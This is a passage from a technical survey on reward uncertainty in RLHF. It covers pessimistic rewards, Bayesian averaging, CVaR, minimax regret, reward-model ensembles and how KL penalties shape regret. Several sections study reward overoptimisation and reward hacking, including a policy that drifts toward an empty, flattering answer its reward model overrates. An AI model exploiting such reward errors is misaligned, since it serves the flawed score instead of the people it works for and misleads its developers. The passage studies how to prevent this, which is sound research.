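In the original case with responses A, B and C, the plug-in policy had a regret of 0.5 after ten comparisons. A pessimist who measures rewards relative to C, the existing system, and subtracts two standard errors scores A at −1.42 and B at −0.85. Both are below zero, so the pessimist keeps C and has a regret of 1. Even if the sample had shown A's true advantage of 1 exactly, A would have needed about 20 comparisons with C to score above zero. This caution may still be sensible if replacing a working system with a worse one does more harm than missing an improvement, but regret counts both losses equally.

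The theory does not give a practical value for how much to subtract. The proof requires $f$ to be the bound from Lemma 3.1, which is so loose that a developer who used it with a realistic dataset would often stay at the reference point. In practice, developers tune the amount of pessimism, as Liu, Lu and colleagues did by comparing results on a test set. The resulting policy may be good, but the theorem's guarantee, which holds with probability $1-\delta$, no longer applies to it. Cen and colleagues reply that their objective avoids explicit uncertainty estimates. This removes the need for a confidence set, but developers must still choose $\alpha$. Ensembles of reward models instead estimate uncertainty from disagreement between the models, which also involves approximations.

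A policy trained on a pessimistic reward can still move far from the data. PET's best summarisation policy moved much further from the reference than the penalised policy with a similar score. Adding a KL penalty to the pessimistic reward lowered the win rate, which suggests that the penalty excluded good policies that the adjusted reward model could already distinguish from bad ones.

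## Optimising over many plausible rewards

A confidence set divides rewards into plausible and implausible ones and treats all the plausible ones alike. A Bayesian developer instead gives each reward function a probability. They start from a *prior*, a distribution describing their beliefs before seeing any data, and update it with the observed choices to get a *posterior*. The value of a policy is then uncertain too, and the developer has to decide whether to maximise its average, its lower tail or its worst case.

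### Why the average reward is enough

A developer who cares only about expected reward can ignore everything about the posterior except its mean. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), proved this for systems that infer a reward from an expert's behaviour. Let $R$ be a reward function drawn from the posterior and $\bar r=\mathbb E[R]$ its mean. In the one-step setting,

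$$\mathbb E_R[V_R(\pi)]=\mathbb E_R\,\mathbb E_{x,y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)]=\mathbb E_{x,y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb E_R[R(x,y)]=V_{\bar r}(\pi).$$

We can swap the two averages because neither the prompts nor the policy's responses depend on $R$. In a problem with many steps and fixed dynamics, the value is still linear in the reward, $V_R(\pi)=w(\pi)\cdot R$, where $w(\pi)$ gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state. The expected value over $R$ is $w(\pi)\cdot\bar r$, so the best policy for $\bar r$ has the highest expected value.

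The same policy minimises expected regret, because the best achievable value under each $R$ does not depend on the policy chosen. A KL penalty does not depend on $R$, so the result also holds for the penalised objective.

Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for every $p$-norm of the losses in the different states, but their proof covers only the sum. A counterexample for the largest loss ($p = \infty$) has two equally likely rewards and two states. In each state, the action with the higher mean reward loses 1 under one reward and nothing under the other. The loss occurs under the first reward in the first state and under the second reward in the second state, so the largest loss is 1 whichever reward is true. Switching the second state's action to one that loses 1.1 under the first reward and nothing under the second raises the expected total loss from 1 to 1.05 but lowers the expected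 largest loss from 1 to 0.55. Regret averages over prompts, so this problem does not affect it.

The theorem also assumes that the agent will learn nothing more about the reward. Suppose one answer is worth 0.5 for certain and another is worth 1 with probability 40% and 0 otherwise. For a single choice, the first answer is better. But if the agent sees the true reward of whatever it tries and then faces the same choice ten more times, it does better to start with the second answer and then repeat whichever answer is worth more. This gives an expected total of 7.4, compared with 5.5 for always giving the first answer.

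### How the prior changes the choice

Replacing the point estimate with the posterior mean removes the optimizer's curse if the prior is right. Let $D$ be the data and $\hat k$ the option with the highest posterior mean. Since $D$ determines $\hat k$,

$$\mathbb E[\,r(\hat k)\mid D\,]=\bar r(\hat k).$$

The chosen option is therefore worth its score on average, however many options there were. This average is over both the samples and the true rewards drawn from the prior. For a particular set of true rewards, the score can still be too high or too low.

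In the hundred-option example, where the standard errors are 0.1 for the good option and 1 for the 99 worthless ones, the posterior means depend heavily on the prior. Under a normal prior with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, the posterior mean is the estimate multiplied by $\tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$, where $s$ is the estimate's standard error. The table gives the posterior means when the good option's estimate is 1 and the highest estimate among the others is 2.5.

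| Prior variance | Good option | Best of the others | Chance of picking the good option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.23 | over 99.9% |

Both priors shrink the noisy estimates more than the precise one, but the wider prior does not shrink them enough. Under that prior, a hundred options would regularly include some worth 2 or more, so a rating of 2.5 seems to reflect both good luck and a good option.

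The developer could discover this mistake from the ratings. If the prior variance were 1, single ratings with a noise variance of 1 would have a total variance of about 2, but the 99 ratings have a variance of about 1, which suggests that the options hardly differ. Estimating the prior variance from the data, which is called *empirical Bayes*, would usually lead to the right choice, because the good option has the higher score whenever the prior variance is below about 0.65.

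The centre of the prior matters as much, since an option with little data gets a score close to it. With a variance of 0.1 and a centre of 2, the best of the worthless options scores 2.05 and the good option scores 1.09. A Bayesian agent is therefore cautious about unfamiliar options only if its prior for them is centred on a low reward.

Shrinkage also can't correct a wrong choice caused by an unlucky sample when the data measure every option equally well. In the case with ten comparisons, placing independent normal priors with variance 1 on A's and B's advantages over C lowers A's score from 0.41 to 0.24 and B's from 1.39 to 0.72. B's score is now closer to its true value of 0.5, but the policy still picks B.

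### Caution about the lower tail

The posterior mean treats a certain reward of 0.5 and an even chance of 0 or 1 as equally good. A developer who wants to avoid bad outcomes can maximise the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average value over the worst share $1-\alpha$ of the posterior. At $\alpha=0.95$ this is the average over the worst 5%. For any distribution,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha[V_R(\pi)]=\max_c\left\{c-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,c-V_R(\pi))\big]\right\}.$$

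If the posterior is normal, CVaR at 95% equals the mean minus 2.06 standard deviations, so it has the same form as the pessimistic scores for separate options.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, maximise a mixture of the two criteria:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E[V_R(\pi)]+(1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha[V_R(\pi)].$$

Representing the posterior by a finite number of sampled rewards turns the problem into a linear programme, which can be solved efficiently. Maximising the 5% quantile itself would be NP-hard, and the quantile does not depend on how bad the outcomes below it are. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) uses the same formula for CVaR in a policy gradient method.

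In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, a factory must decide when to replace machine parts. The cost of doing nothing is low on average but has a long tail that grows as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 reward functions from the prior and set $\alpha=0.99$. With $\lambda=1$, the policy never replaces parts. With $\lambda=0$, it always replaces them in the oldest of four states and sometimes in the two before it. With intermediate values, it gives up a little expected reward for a large improvement in the tail.

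### Worst reward and worst regret

Some criteria don't require probabilities. One maximises the lowest plausible reward, and another, *minimax regret*, minimises the largest plausible regret. These two can select different policies from each other and from the Bayesian criteria. In this example, one reward function has probability 10% and the other 90%.

| Answer | Reward (10%) | Reward (90%) | Mean | CVaR at 80% | Worst reward | Worst regret |
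|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Moderate | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Bold | −1.0 | 1.4 | 1.16 | 0.20 | −1.0 | 1.3 |

The bold answer has the highest mean reward, the cautious one has the highest worst reward, and the moderate one is best by both CVaR and worst regret. The cautious answer scores only 0.1 higher than the moderate one under the first reward and 0.7 lower under the second. The worst-reward criterion ignores the larger difference because it depends only on each answer's lowest reward.

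The worst-reward choice also depends on the reference point, as in the flattery problem. If the developer measures rewards relative to one of these three answers, the worst-reward rule chooses that answer, because its relative reward is always 0 while each of the others falls below 0 under at least one of the two reward functions. Worst regret does not depend on the reference point, because it compares answers under the same reward function and any shift in level cancels.

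Brown and colleagues also apply CVaR to the policy's advantage over a demonstrator, who serves as the reference. In a small grid world, the demonstrator avoided red cells, but the demonstration did not show how large the penalty for entering them was. With $\lambda=0$, the version measured against the demonstrator avoided red entirely. The version without a reference took a short cut through a red cell, because some of the sampled rewards also penalised the ordinary white cells, which made a long detour risky too.

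Minimax regret has its own weakness, because an answer nobody would choose can change the decision. For example, a fourth answer might be worth 5 under the first reward and −10 under the second. If the policy must always give the same answer, the cautious answer now has a worst regret of 4.7 and the moderate one 4.8, so the choice switches to the cautious answer. A language model has a vast number of possible answers, so the result depends heavily on which rewards the developer considers plausible for strange answers.

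### Minimising worst-case regret for a language model

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, turn minimax regret into a training method. They consider all distributions over rewards within a given Wasserstein distance of the fitted reward. This distance is the least average cost of changing one distribution into the other, where the cost is how far the rewards have to move. Since only mean rewards affect a policy's value, the problem for one prompt reduces to

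$$\min_\pi\;\max_{\|s-\hat r\|_1\le\delta}\Big[\max_i s_i-\sum_j\pi_j s_j\Big],$$

where $s$ lists the plausible rewards of the responses and $\delta$ limits the total error across them.

To find the worst case, compare the policy with a single response $i$. Raising that response's reward by $\delta$ adds $\delta(1-\pi_i)$ to the regret. Lowering another response's reward by $\delta$ adds $\delta\pi_j$, which is never more. The worst regret is therefore

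$$\max_i\{\hat r_i+\delta(1-\pi_i)\}-\sum_j\pi_j\hat r_j.$$

The greatest threat comes from responses with a high estimated reward and a low probability. The policy that minimises this expression gives each response except the top one a probability of $\max(0,\hat r_i-t)/\delta$, for some threshold $t$, and gives the top response the remaining probability. When $\delta$ is small, this is the plug-in policy, and as $\delta$ grows, it approaches a uniform distribution.

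For the fitted rewards of 0.41 for A, 1.39 for B and 0 for C, $\delta=2$ is large enough to include the true rewards. The threshold is then 0, and the policy gives B a probability of 80%, A 20% and C 0%. Its true reward is 0.60, compared with 0.50 for the plug-in policy. Maximising the worst reward with the same $\delta$ means maximising $\sum_j\pi_j\hat r_j-\delta\max_j\pi_j$. The resulting policy gives each response a probability of one third and has a true reward of 0.50.

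Wang and colleagues prove that if $\hat r$ ranks the responses correctly, the regret policy's true reward is at least as high as that of the worst-reward policy. The theorem doesn't apply to the case above, where the ranking is wrong. The set of plausible rewards also doesn't account for which responses the data cover. In the hundred-option example, every option would get the same allowance for error, and the policy would still give most of its probability to worthless options with lucky ratings.

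The full set of answers is too large to search, so the algorithm uses a group of sampled answers. It adds a bonus to the reward of answers with high estimated rewards and low probabilities, and replaces the maximum with a smooth version that spreads the bonus over several answers. The algorithm builds on GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each sampled answer with others to the same prompt. The allowance $\delta$ grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy.

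In their experiments, a policy with 0.5 billion parameters trained against one reward model, and a larger reward model scored it. The table shows the largest increase in that score during training, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak gain |
|---|---|
| Worst regret, smooth bonus and growing δ | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Worst regret, bonus for a single answer | 1.17 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance penalty | 1.00 |
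| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 |
| Worst reward | 0.79 |

The comparison supports the argument that worst-case reward is too cautious. It is weaker evidence for minimax regret itself, since the simpler version did worse than plain GRPO. Wang and colleagues also used the stronger judge to calibrate $\delta$ and other settings. A developer without such a judge could not tune them this way or stop at the peak.

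### An exponential average of the plausible rewards

Between the mean and the worst case lies a criterion that fits easily into the KL-penalised objective. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a reward model that gives each response a distribution $p(r|x,y)$ instead of a single score. An adversary may replace this with a less favourable distribution $Q$, at a cost proportional to the KL divergence between them:

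$$\tilde r(x,y)=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

The solution follows the derivation of the best penalised policy. Let $Q^*$ be proportional to $p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]+\beta\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*),$$

which is smallest when $Q=Q^*$. The effective reward is therefore

$$\tilde r(x,y)=-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

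For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expectation is $\exp(-\mu/\beta+\sigma^2/(2\beta^2))$, so

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

Developers often train an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that score the same response. The formula gives three common rules for combining their scores. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean score, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives the lowest score. The normal approximation gives the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

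The normal approximation can be poor when scores fall into two groups. If eight of ten members score a response 2 and the other two score it −2, the mean is 1.2 and the variance 2.56. At $\beta=0.25$, the exact formula gives −1.6, while the approximation gives −3.9, which is far below every member's score. The variance estimate is also unreliable in small ensembles. Hahami and colleagues note that with five members and normally distributed scores, its relative standard error is 71%.

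They suggest using the same $\beta$ in the effective reward as in the policy's KL penalty, which leaves no extra constant to tune. They acknowledge, however, that the two coefficients have different roles and need not be equal. In the hundred-option example, if we treat each estimate as the mean of a normal distribution, the best of the worthless options typically has the higher effective reward unless $\beta$ is below about 0.33. A $\beta$ chosen for the KL penalty may not be that small.

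Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version, $\beta\log\mathbb E_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which adds $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ to $\mu$ in the normal case. They call it Bayesian-optimal under a model in which a response succeeds with probability $e^{r/\beta}$. A developer who wants to maximise expected reward minus a KL penalty has a different goal and should still use $\mu$, so this result doesn't conflict with the posterior-mean theorem. The paper explains how the rules are related, but its main text contains no experiments, so it doesn't show which one trains better policies.

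### Ensembles of neural reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the three rules on language models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the true reward and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They trained five smaller reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples.

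With best-of-$n$ sampling from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final true reward over that of a single reward model by about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it. Taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalising its variance prevented overoptimisation in both cases, but taking the mean did not when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the first two methods still needed a KL penalty, but a coefficient of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final reward.

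These results are for the reward at the end of a fixed amount of training, whereas Wang and colleagues compare the highest reward reached during training. An ensemble that prevents a late decline can finish with a higher reward than ordinary PPO even if its peak is lower. This may partly explain why ensembles score below ordinary PPO in their table, though the models and data also differ.

Varying the random seed captures only some of the uncertainty. For a linear reward with fixed features, the likelihood has a single maximum, so five models fitted to the same comparisons would be identical. In the case with A, B and C, all five would overrate B by 0.89, and the variance between them would be zero. Measuring sampling error requires fitting each model to a different random resample of the comparisons. Coste and colleagues used the same data for every model because training on less of it gave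 worse reward models.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each, giving 25 per task and size. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

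Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds worked better than those whose members differed only in later training, and both worked better than single models. Eisenstein and colleagues found that using the ensemble's lowest score worked less well than using the mean, the median or the mean minus one standard deviation. They also had to fix the level of the rewards, because if one member scored everything lower than the others did, its scores alone would determine the result under the lowest-score rule. To do this, they added a small penalty to the training loss that kept the sum of the two rewards in each comparison near zero.

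*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule to DPO. Each member of the ensemble is a policy, and its implicit reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of its probability ratio to the reference policy. Before taking the minimum, the method subtracts each member's average reward over held-out responses to the same prompt, which again gives the members a common baseline.

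### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Training and running several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead puts three output layers on one shared network. PPO reached a similar true reward with the shared network as with three separate models, in a test with 1.3-billion-parameter reward models and a 6.7-billion-parameter model as the true reward. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights added inside the network) resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear output layers. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that ensemble members need to differ in more than the last stage of training.

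A Bayesian last layer avoids multiple models altogether. It treats the network's features as fixed and places a posterior on the weights $\theta$ that turn them into a reward. With a normal prior of variance $\tau^2$ on each weight, the posterior is approximately normal with covariance $H^{-1}$, where

$$H=\sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\,z_iz_i^\top+\frac{1}{\tau^2}I.$$

The variance of the reward gap between two responses whose features differ by $u$ is then $u^\top H^{-1}u$. In the earlier example with 990 comparisons of length and 10 of politeness, a prior variance of 1 gives standard deviations of 0.07 for the length weight and 0.58 for the politeness weight. With no comparisons of politeness, the standard deviation of the politeness weight would stay at 1, correctly reflecting the missing data. The variance can reflect missing data only for differences that the features represent.

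*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) also estimates uncertainty from a single reward model. The experiments used a policy and a reward model with 7 billion parameters each, and a 13-billion-parameter model as the true reward. The estimated uncertainty generally rose during training when the estimated and true rewards diverged, and it tracked the divergence better than an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models of similar total size. However, almost any quantity that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point would also rise during training, so a stricter test would check whether the estimate identifies the overrated answers at a single point in training.

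### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found several faults that no ensemble removed. Summarisation models trained for factual accuracy wrote overly short summaries, those trained for quality wrote overly long ones, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. All the reward models in the ensemble gave these outputs high scores, so combining the scores differently could not help.

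Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone cannot reveal such an error. If all five members overrate flattering answers by 1, their scores are the same as if flattering answers really were better by 1 and the members were right. In general, adding any function $h(x,y)$ to the true reward and subtracting it from every member's error leaves every score unchanged. No statistic computed from the scores can distinguish the two cases, so the developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as new human judgements or a program that checks answers.

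More comparisons of the same kind do not help either. In the earlier example, where the reward model's only input is length, models fitted to resampled data would all have the same wrong weight, and a Bayesian posterior would narrow around that weight. The reported uncertainty would disappear even though the regret remained.

A simple model shows what an ensemble can do. Let each of $J$ members have an error $c+u_j$, where $c$ is shared and the $u_j$ are independent with equal variance. Then

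$$\text{Var}(\text{mean error})=\text{Var}(c)+\frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb E[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u),$$

where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores for one response. Averaging reduces only the individual part of the error, and disagreement measures only that part. If the total variance is 1 and half of it is shared, the highest of 1,000 equally good responses is overrated by 3.2 with one member and 2.5 with five, assuming normal errors that are independent across responses. Adding members without limit lowers this only to 2.3. If the five members had shared no error, it would have been 1.4.

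Afrin and Shihab measured this on several language-model judges and found that four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. They then compared ways of combining five judges on school mathematics problems with answers a program could check. For each of 120 test problems, the judges picked from 32 answers written by a small model. Ranking the answers by the mean of the five scores gave a correct pick on 12 problems, ranking them by the lowest of the five gave 13, and using the best single judge gave 9. Compared with the average single judge, the five together raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). No rule was clearly better than the mean, but 120 problems may be too few to detect a moderate difference.

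Estimating the shared error requires an outside measure of quality, which is usually noisy too. If a developer subtracts one noisy measure from every judge's score, its noise appears in all the differences and looks like an error that the judges share. Afrin and Shihab correct for this by using two measures with independent errors and taking the covariance between the two sets of differences, so that the noise cancels on average. They used this method to bound the error of the selected answer on the mathematics problems. With 80 problems for the estimate, the bound was no tighter than the range of the scores, and they calculate that useful precision would require about 100,000 pairs of answers.

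## How a KL penalty changes the effect of reward error

A KL penalty limits how far an error in the estimated reward can move the policy. Unlike pessimism, Bayesian averaging and ensembles, it does not change the reward estimate used in training. It also changes how fast regret shrinks with more data. Once the reward error is small compared with $\beta$, halving the error cuts regularised regret to about a quarter.

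### Regret as a divergence between two policies

Let $\pi^*_\beta$ be the policy that maximises true reward minus the KL penalty, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that maximises estimated reward minus the same penalty. The rearrangement behind the closed-form policy also works for the true reward. For each prompt and every policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*_\beta).$$

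The first term on the right is the highest value any policy can reach, so the second is what $\pi$ loses. Averaging over prompts gives an exact formula, which Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, derives in the same way:

$$\text{regularised regret}(\hat\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb E_x\big[\text{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*_\beta)\big].$$

In the case with responses A, B and C, the divergence is 0.22 and $\beta=1$, which reproduces the regularised regret of 0.22 found earlier.

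To see how this depends on the reward error $e=\hat r-r$, let $\pi_\gamma$ be the best penalised policy for the mixed reward $r+\gamma e$. As $\gamma$ rises from 0 to 1, $\pi_\gamma$ moves from $\pi^*_\beta$ to $\hat\pi$. The derivative of $\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\gamma\|\pi^*_\beta)$ with respect to $\gamma$ is $\gamma\,\text{Var}_{\pi_\gamma}(e)/\beta$, and therefore

$$\text{regularised regret}(\hat\pi)=\frac1\beta\int_0^1\gamma\;\mathbb E_x\big[\text{Var}_{\pi_\gamma}(e)\big]\,d\gamma\;\approx\;\frac{\mathbb E_x\big[\text{Var}_{\pi^*_\beta}(\hat r-r)\big]}{2\beta}.$$

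The approximation holds when the error is small compared with $\beta$, because $\pi_\gamma$ then changes little as $\gamma$ varies. Regret depends on the variance of the error among responses to the same prompt, so an error that raises every score equally causes no regret.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, introduced a version of this argument. They bound the regret by $\mathbb E_{\pi_\gamma}[e^2]/\beta$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. (Their lemma also states an equality, which is missing a factor of $\gamma$, but the bound is correct.)

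### Two responses

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the reference policy gives each the same probability, and their true rewards differ by 1. With $\beta=1$, the best penalised policy gives the better response a probability of 73%.

| Estimated gap | Probability of the better response | Regularised regret | Variance formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.0206 | 0.0246 |
| 1.25 | 78% | 0.0057 | 0.0061 |
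| 0.75 | 68% | 0.0066 | 0.0061 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.0280 | 0.0246 |

Halving the error from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the regret by a factor of 3.6 when the estimate is too high and 4.2 when it is too low.

The three-term decomposition of regret shows where the reduction comes from. With an estimated gap of 1.5, the two error terms sum to 0.0433. They are small because the comparator and the trained policy put similar probabilities on each response, so most of the error cancels. The optimisation gap is −0.0226, which leaves a regret of 0.0206 after rounding. The usual proof drops the optimisation gap because it is never positive and bounds the two error terms separately, so its bound on regret is proportional to the error.

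An unpenalised plug-in policy would pick the better response in every row and lose nothing. The penalised policy incurs a small loss from every error, because its target includes the exact probability of each response.

### When the fast rate begins

The mean squared error of a fitted reward usually shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so the variance formula implies a regret of order $1/n$. Suppose annotators compare the two responses above $n$ times. With $\beta=1$ and an even reference policy, the trained policy's probability for each response equals its win rate in the data. Its expected regularised regret is then about $1/(2n)$ whatever the true gap, which is 0.005 after 100 comparisons and 0.00125 after 400. The unpenalised plug-in policy has a plain regret of about $0.34/\sqrt n$ at the gap where that regret is largest, which is 0.034 after 100 comparisons and 0.017 after 400.

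The fast rate begins only when the error is smaller than $\beta$. Let $w$ be the difference between the largest and smallest error on a prompt. The variance is then at most $w^2/4$, and the two error terms together are at most $w$, so

$$\text{regularised regret}\le\min\left(w,\;\frac{w^2}{8\beta}\right)$$

if the same $w$ applies to every prompt. When two responses have nearly equal rewards, the standard error of their estimated gap is $2/\sqrt n$. It falls to $\beta$ after $4/\beta^2$ comparisons, which is 4 for $\beta=1$, 400 for $\beta=0.1$ and 40,000 for $\beta=0.01$. Before that point, regret generally shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

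Suppose the reward is linear with $d$ weights, the reward gaps are small, and annotators compare pairs drawn independently from the reference policy. The variance formula then gives an expected regret of about $d/(\beta n)$. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proves an upper bound of this order, up to logarithmic factors. The bound assumes that the comparisons vary along every feature and that no candidate policy raises the probability of a response by more than a fixed factor.

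With LLaMA 7B's 4,096 features, the root-mean-square error, $\sqrt{2d/n}$, falls to 0.1 only after about 820,000 comparisons. A developer using $\beta=0.1$ with fewer comparisons should not expect the fast rate. With $\beta=1$, about 8,200 comparisons are enough.

Cho and Sun mainly study differential privacy, which adds noise to training so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data were included. The noise adds an error of about $\sqrt d/(n\epsilon_p)$ to the weights, where a smaller $\epsilon_p$ means stricter privacy. This error is squared too, so it adds only about $d/(\beta n^2\epsilon_p^2)$ to the regret. With more than roughly $1/\epsilon_p^2$ comparisons, the privacy error is smaller than the ordinary sampling error.

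No method can avoid the change of rate. Suppose two responses differ in reward by $c$ and the data give no hint which is better. The safest policy stays at the even reference, and its regularised regret is

$$\beta\log\cosh\left(\frac{c}{2\beta}\right),$$

a function that also appears in Cho and Sun's lower bound. It is about $c^2/(8\beta)$ when $c$ is much smaller than $\beta$ and about $c/2$ when $c$ is much larger. Since $n$ comparisons cannot reliably reveal the sign of a gap near $1/\sqrt n$, some problem always leaves a regret of order $1/(\beta n)$ or $1/\sqrt n$, whichever is smaller.

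### What the data must cover

The variance formula averages the error over policies between $\pi^*_\beta$ and $\hat\pi$, while the data usually come from the reference policy. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, handle the mismatch without pessimism. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the closed form multiplies each reference probability by a factor between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$. The error under any of these policies is therefore at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times the error under the reference policy. With $N$ candidate rewards, regularised regret is at most of order

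$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}\log N}{\beta n}.$$

Wu and colleagues prove this rate for Bradley-Terry choices and for general preferences that no single reward can explain. In their simulations, the plug-in method did about as well as methods with explicit confidence bounds. The exponential factor is only 2.7 at $\beta=1$, but it is 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$ and 485 million at $\beta=0.05$.

Such a factor can reflect a real danger, as in the earlier example of a reward model that scores an empty, flattering answer 1 although its true reward is 0. Suppose the reference policy writes this answer once in 10,000 tries, and every other answer has a true reward of 0.5 and is scored correctly.

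| β | Share of flattering answers | True reward | Regularised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016% | 0.4999 | 0.00006 |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.493 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 0.156 | 0.63 |

An overrated answer with reference probability $q$ and a score $h$ above the rest gets most of the policy's probability when $\beta$ falls below about $h/\log(1/q)$, which is 0.054 here. Halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 crosses this threshold.

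**Good coverage everywhere.** Zhao, Ye and colleagues avoid the exponential factor in $1/\beta$ by assuming coverage of every response. Their coefficient $D^2$ limits how large the squared difference between two candidate rewards can be on any response, relative to its average under the reference policy. An allowance for shifts that depend only on the prompt makes the condition suitable for comparisons. Their algorithm has two stages:

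1. Collect comparisons of responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, fit a reward and compute its penalised policy. The number needed is of order $e^BD^2\log(N/\delta)/\beta^2$, where $B$ is the largest possible reward.
2. Collect about $e^B\log(N/\delta)/(\beta\varepsilon)$ comparisons of responses from that intermediate policy, and refit the reward to all the data.

With probability at least $1-6\delta$, the final policy has a regularised regret of order $\varepsilon$. The first stage brings the reward error below $\beta$ on every response. This keeps the intermediate policy's probabilities within a constant factor of those of every policy in the variance formula, so the second stage measures the error on the responses that most affect the regret.

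Coverage affects only the first stage, and the number of comparisons that stage needs does not depend on $\varepsilon$. With $D^2=100$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, each stage needs about 10,000 comparisons, ignoring constants, logarithms and $e^B$. If all the data come from the reference policy, the corresponding bound is $D^2/(\beta\varepsilon)$, or one million comparisons.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues also prove that, when $\beta<1/4$ and $\varepsilon<1/256$, there is a problem on which every algorithm needs at least a constant times the smaller of $\log N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ and $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. The first quantity matches the number of comparisons in their second stage, except for the factor $e^B$, which comes from the Bradley-Terry model.

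**Good coverage of one policy.** In the flattery example, the data cover $\pi^*_\beta$ almost perfectly because that policy rarely flatters. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows that a pessimistic method can exploit this. The method fits a pessimistic reward to noisy ratings, then computes the penalised policy for that reward. About $D^2_*\log N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ ratings are enough for a regularised regret of $\varepsilon$, where $D^2_*$ averages the coverage coefficient over the responses of $\pi^*_\beta$ alone. An extension to comparisons has a similar rate.

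The proof depends on every error having the same sign. With high probability, the pessimistic score of every response is too low. Moving from $\pi^*_\beta$ towards $\hat\pi$ shifts probability away from the responses with the largest errors. In symbols,

$$\frac{d}{d\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{\pi_\gamma}[e^2]=\frac1\beta\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_\gamma}(e^2,e)\le0\qquad\text{if }e\le0,$$

because $e^2$ falls as a negative $e$ rises towards zero. The mean squared error is therefore largest at $\pi^*_\beta$, so the data need to cover only that policy. If some errors are positive, as for the flattering answer, the covariance can be positive and the argument fails.

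Zhao, Ji and colleagues also prove that poor coverage of $\pi^*_\beta$ unavoidably multiplies the number of ratings needed in the worst case. Let the coverage coefficient $C^*$ be the largest factor by which $\pi^*_\beta$ raises any reference probability. On some problem with this coefficient, every algorithm needs at least order $C^*\log N\,\min\{1/(\beta\varepsilon),1/\varepsilon^2\}$ ratings. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, $C^*$ is at most $e^{1/\beta}$ and can be much smaller.

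**Both rates in one problem.** Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, find nearly matching upper and lower bounds for $S$ prompts with $A$ separate responses each. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret of their pessimistic method is

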